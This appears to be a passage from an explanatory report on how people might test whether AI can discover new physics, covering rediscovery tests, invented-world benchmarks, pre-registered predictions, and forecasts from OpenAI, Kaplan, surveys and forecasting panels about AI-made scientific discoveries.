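Systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a broader goal than new physics. His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) calls for AI that can autonomously "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The prize only symbolizes the quality he has in mind. The machine must produce a continuous flow of discoveries, choose its own topics and explain why its results matter. His challenge therefore measures reliability and judgement, which Altman's tests leave out.

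Kitano's challenge is also slow to score. Peter Higgs waited 49 years for his Nobel Prize. The committees also give science prizes to people, so Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, and the system itself wasn't a laureate. Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human. Because he expects to start with biology, a machine could meet it without doing any physics.

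Rediscoveries of known science are much quicker to score than new discoveries. Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, proposes seven tests based on past discoveries, including Kepler's laws, the equation for a vibrating string, Maxwell's equations and a fast method of sorting numbers. The AI gets data or a simulator but must not learn from human writing that could reveal the answer. In the string and Maxwell tests, it must also start with no knowledge of calculus. Yin compares passing to beating an amateur at the board game Go, and thinks a machine that passed most of the tests would be on the way to making important discoveries of its own.

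The ban on human knowledge prevents cheating, but it also excludes today's language models, which learn from human writing. Hassabis's 1911 test is less strict because it allows old texts. Another problem is that simulators may not follow real physics. For the test on laws of motion, Yin suggests the video game Minecraft, and his sample program puts a stone block in mid-air and checks on it a second later, but stone doesn't fall in Minecraft.

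Krenn and colleagues object more generally to rediscovery as a test. The people who build the program know what it is supposed to find, and they may unintentionally steer it there, for instance through how they represent the data. Success is then weak evidence that the program could find something new.

### Invented laws

Researchers can avoid memorised answers by inventing physical laws. In one of Zhang's imaginary worlds, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. A model reads everyday descriptions of what happens there, works out rules, states them precisely and uses them to predict new cases. Three leading models of early 2026 passed 6 of 15 trials in this world and none in a more complicated one. In the more complicated world, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often reverted to ordinary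 physics to calculate its size. When Zhang asked them to review their work, they missed their errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

DiscoverPhysics adds experiments. To pass one of its 22 worlds, an agent needs both accurate predictions and a good explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. It did worst in worlds where something was hidden, such as an extra dimension or particles resembling dark matter.

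In both tests, the model knows it is supposed to find a law. By contrast, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* tells the model only to explore its simulated room. A run counts as a discovery only if the final report states the altered law correctly and supports it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 16.7 percent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7 percent of its runs, but its experiments never fully supported its claims.

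One of Astra's better experiments shows what the test can measure. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each collision was flipping the colour of both. Astra found two red balls and made them collide. A swap would leave both red, while a flip would turn both blue. Both stayed red, so the balls were swapping colours.

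In another scene, a force pushed a red ball northwards but paused whenever the model pushed or threw something. Astra dropped its original plan so that it could investigate the ball's delayed restart, and it found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan. Astra's success rate rose to 28.6 percent when the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, which suggests that noticing what needs explaining is part of the difficulty. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40.

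The test also detects false discoveries. In a control room with ordinary physics, a judge rejected 36.1 percent of the reports because they claimed a strange law or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek's model concluded that a grey tile reduced friction, although the ball it had pushed across the tile was already moving.

Tests in invented worlds are quick to score and allow many attempts, so they can measure reliability better than the search for real physics can. But a person designed every law in DiscoverPhysics, so success there cannot show that a machine has ideas beyond human reach. The simulations contain few objects and, apart from some random noise in DiscoverPhysics, none of the faults of real equipment. DiscoverPhysics also warns that developers could train models to do well on the benchmark without making them better at science.

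### Predictions on the record

The physicist writing for Science 2.0 would be more impressed by a prediction about the real world. He wants the AI to give a number and its uncertainty, and its developers to publish both before anyone has the data. Independent experimenters would then test the prediction. Publishing first would rule out the possibility that the answer was in the training data, and would distinguish a prediction from an explanation of something already known, such as Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit.

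A narrow prediction is harder to get right by luck. If the plausible values of a quantity cover a range 100 times as wide as the AI's prediction, a random guess would be right about 1 percent of the time, and three independent guesses would all be right about one time in a million. The developers would have to publish every prediction, including failed ones. The predicted value would also have to differ from what accepted theories imply, because otherwise a correct answer would show only that the AI can calculate.

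For quantum gravity, this test could take as long as Altman's. It would be much faster for new materials, where an experiment may take months, but success there would usually be a new result in a known theory or a new law found in data. Publishing a prediction in advance does not show who came up with it, so the company would also have to release the agent's logs to let outsiders check whether a physicist had helped.

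## When do forecasters expect AI to discover new physics?

Hardly anyone has predicted when AI will produce a new fundamental theory of physics. Most forecasts are about milestones that are easier to define, such as an AI writing excellent theory papers or solving a famous mathematical problem. Many of the boldest forecasts come from people who sell AI.

### What OpenAI expects

In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*. He did not mention physics in that prediction. Later in the post, he wondered what people would have discovered by 2035 and suggested that they might go from "solving high-energy physics one year" to starting to colonise space the next, but he did not explain what solving high-energy physics would involve.

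He went further that September in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that "in another couple of years" it would become "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. Calling such discoveries plausible is a weaker claim than predicting that AI will make them. They could also include calculations too long for anyone to do by hand, which physicists have used computers for since the 1940s.

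OpenAI gave a more cautious forecast in *AI progress and recommendations*. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that it would have systems capable of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision. It would research AI, where experiments usually involve running programs. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined that goal itself and did its own assessment of whether it had been met. Meeting the 2028 target might give physicists better AI models,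 but it would not show that a machine can choose good questions in physics.

### Kaplan's even odds

The most specific forecast about physicists comes from Jared Kaplan, who left theoretical physics in 2019 to work on AI and later co-founded Anthropic. In Wolchover's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, published in January 2026, he gave even odds that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years, which means between early 2028 and early 2029. He expected AI to write papers "pretty autonomously" that were as good as those of Edward Witten or of his own PhD supervisor, Nima Arkani-Hamed. The summary of his CERN talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?* (Kaplan, 2024), had called it plausible that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. Kaplan knows the field well, but his company sells the kind of AI that could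 replace physicists.

4gravitons, a former particle physicist who is now a science writer, replies to Kaplan in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that AI might write papers that physicists enjoy and trust as much as Witten's. He argues that universities would still want to hire people who can win grants, which an AI cannot apply for, and that each subfield would make its own rules about AI. Theorists could therefore keep their jobs even if Kaplan is right about the papers.

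Papers of that quality might not contain a new fundamental theory either. Witten is among the most admired living theorists, but no experiment has confirmed a new fundamental theory he proposed.

Woit wrote in *Some Notes on AI* that Kaplan's forecast seemed unlikely to him, "but we'll see soon". Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover that chatbots make mistakes and that physics students rely on them too much. Matthew Schwartz's experience partly supports both sides. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, he described guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation and finishing a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude's work was sloppy enough that he needed his expertise to judge its accuracy. He concluded that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet", but that he could not have worked this way three months earlier.

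### What surveys predict

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report an October 2023 survey for the research group AI Impacts, which asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. The task closest to physics was to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. About 250 people gave estimates for each task, and their combined forecast for this one was a 50% chance of it being feasible by 2035. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

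Whether AI can already do this depends on the virtual world. In an example that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give in the journal version, an agent experiments with a ball in a game engine and outputs Newton's laws of motion. AI-Newton has come close, although people designed its experiments. A current language model could recite the laws without experimenting, so the example no longer tests discovery. DiscoverPhysics and similar tests showed that agents succeed only some of the time when the laws are unfamiliar. A laboratory that spent a year on the problem would probably do much better, so the task may well be feasible already, about nine years before the forecast date.

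The survey's dates also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half gave the probability for given years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group within 34. The two groups' combined date for every task was 2047, while respondents asked about every occupation gave 2116, even though the two milestones are nearly the same.

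Earlier surveys show no steady trend. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019. In one part of it, only two people answered the virtual-world question, and one gave even odds within three years while the other gave even odds within 30.

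The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has a standing panel of experts on AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the panel gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent.

Wladawsky-Berger also reports that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts were asked something else. The corrected version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that they estimated what share of panellists would say the rapid scenario best matched events, and the average expert's answer was 23 percent. An expert could give that answer whatever probability they assigned to the scenario itself. The institute made the correction after criticism in which titotal,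 the physicist who wrote about the falling apple, apparently played an important part.

| What the forecast predicts | Who made it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Very small discoveries in any field | OpenAI | 2026 |
| Discoveries that people cannot make alone | Altman | "Very plausible" from about 2027 |
| Automated research on AI | OpenAI | Target of March 2028 |
| Theory papers as good as Witten's | Kaplan | Even odds by 2028 or early 2029 |
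| The equations of a virtual world | AI researchers | Even odds by 2035 |
| A Millennium Prize problem, with or without human help | The institute's panel | 30 to 81 percent by 2040 |

### Forecasts that have come due

The clearest outcome so far is in mathematics. Grace and colleagues had also asked when AI could take a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without more human input. The forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2050. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, 24 years before that date. The company had set its agents to work on all six open problems, which is close to the task described in the survey, although the Clay Institute has not yet accepted the proof. The forecasting panel did better than the survey, and its optimists did best. One event cannot refute a forecast of 30 percent, but the pessimists' forecast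 covered 15 years and the announcement came within the first.

A skeptic's forecast in physics was wrong in the same direction. The 4gravitons blogger had posted a list of unsolved problems from his old field and said he would take notice if AI solved some of them. One was the nine-loop calculation that Anthropic later published. He had thought it would require a new technique because the known method would need too much computing power. He explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* that Claude did it with the known method for about $1,000. Another group got most of the result around the same time with much less help from AI, so the problem was easier than he had believed. Anthropic paid him to write about the result, and he has not seen the model's logs.

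OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries was too cautious for mathematics. In October 2026 the company also claimed a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. This hypothesis holds that the time a computer needs to solve certain problems grows exponentially with their size, whatever program is used. Hundreds of papers rely on it, so the proof would be a major discovery if it holds up.

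The forecast was more accurate for physics. The gluon formula is a fair example of a small discovery. The Yang–Mills proof may be a larger one, but Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes only "weak existence", which the official description of the prize problem accepts only if the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap. Witten, who helped write that description, told Mint the proof was a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

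These successes do not show that OpenAI's bolder forecasts are reliable. A company that tests its models before anyone else has an advantage when it predicts the next year, and many kinds of results could count as "novel insights". Musk suggested that Grok might find new physics by the end of 2026, which is about a month away, and none of the best-known AI results in physics came from Grok.

People have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but physicists' own forecasts about nature have been too optimistic. In 1981 Witten proposed that undiscovered particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson could explain why the Higgs is so light compared with the Planck scale. The LHC should have been able to produce these particles, and many physicists expected it to, but it has found none. For forecasts that depend on what particles exist, the LHC's results are a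 better guide than AI's progress in mathematics.

### Why many physicists expect quantum gravity to take longer

Kevin Goldstein, a theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, expects the world's best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be "silicon-based" within five years, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. But he thinks a unified theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely in the near future, mainly because experimenters cannot easily reach the energies at which it matters.

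His colleague Vishnu Jejjala points out that OpenAI's models had a known theory, an existing strategy and a computer that could check each line of the Yang–Mills proof. In quantum gravity, someone must first choose the right physical principles. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town adds that physicists have not agreed on what they would need to prove. Without more data, he expects AI to find many theories that fit what is known but no way to choose between them.

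Witten guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", even though the problem is precisely stated. The existence proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the mass gap.

The blog 4gravitons argues that quantum gravity depends less on technical skill than on which unattractive assumptions a physicist is willing to accept. But it also suggests that AI could make progress without experiments. Supporters of string theory claim that its different versions are all parts of one theory, and critics of a rival, loop quantum gravity, claim that it cannot produce a smooth spacetime like ours. If somebody gave these theories exact axioms, an AI might settle such disputes by proof. That could eliminate some candidates, although experimenters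 would still have to test the rest.

Schwartz expected language models to surpass human intelligence in five years. Physics World reports that Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that they give "the consensus response to hard questions", while the best physicists give answers that go against the consensus. Ginsberg's view is more credible than a rival's would be, because his employer would benefit if he were wrong. But most computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so if OpenAI's proof against it holds, a model has already produced a result that goes against the consensus.

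### From task length to discoveries

A popular way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate the length of the tasks AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long software tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours in April 2026, when a survey began for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave even odds that the record would reach eight hours by 2030. Among superforecasters, who have excellent records of past predictions, the median answer was 2028.

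It is tempting to continue the line as far as general relativity. Einstein spent eight years on the theory, or about 16,000 working hours. To get there from 1.5 hours takes

log₂(16,000 / 1.5) ≈ 13.4 doublings

AI would reach 16,000 hours in autumn 2030 if the length doubles every four months, or in early 2034 if it doubles every seven.

Neither date is a sensible forecast for the next fundamental theory. METR's tasks have known solutions and a program can usually score them, but nobody can tell in advance whether eight years of thought about quantum gravity will lead anywhere. Success on one kind of task also carries over poorly to another. Astra, for example, did far worse on the whole projects in FrontierPhysics than on the calculations in TheoPhysEval.

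The trend may also depend on fast feedback. According to 4gravitons, AI has become so good at mathematics because developers can generate huge numbers of practice problems and use Lean to check the answers during training. If a check takes a minute, one computer can do about 500,000 in a year. A year-long experiment provides one answer, and no experiment reaches the energies that matter for quantum gravity.

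Measurements also take time, however quickly the AI thinks. CERN wants to build a 91-kilometre collider, but its member countries will not formally approve and fund it before 2028, according to Wolchover. It would first collide electrons, and would reach about seven times the LHC's energy only after an upgrade towards the end of the century. Kaplan considers such plans irrelevant, because he expects that if any collider is under construction in ten years, AI will be building it. AI builders might shorten the schedule a great deal, but they would still have to dig the tunnel and run the machine, and no theory guarantees that it would find a new particle.
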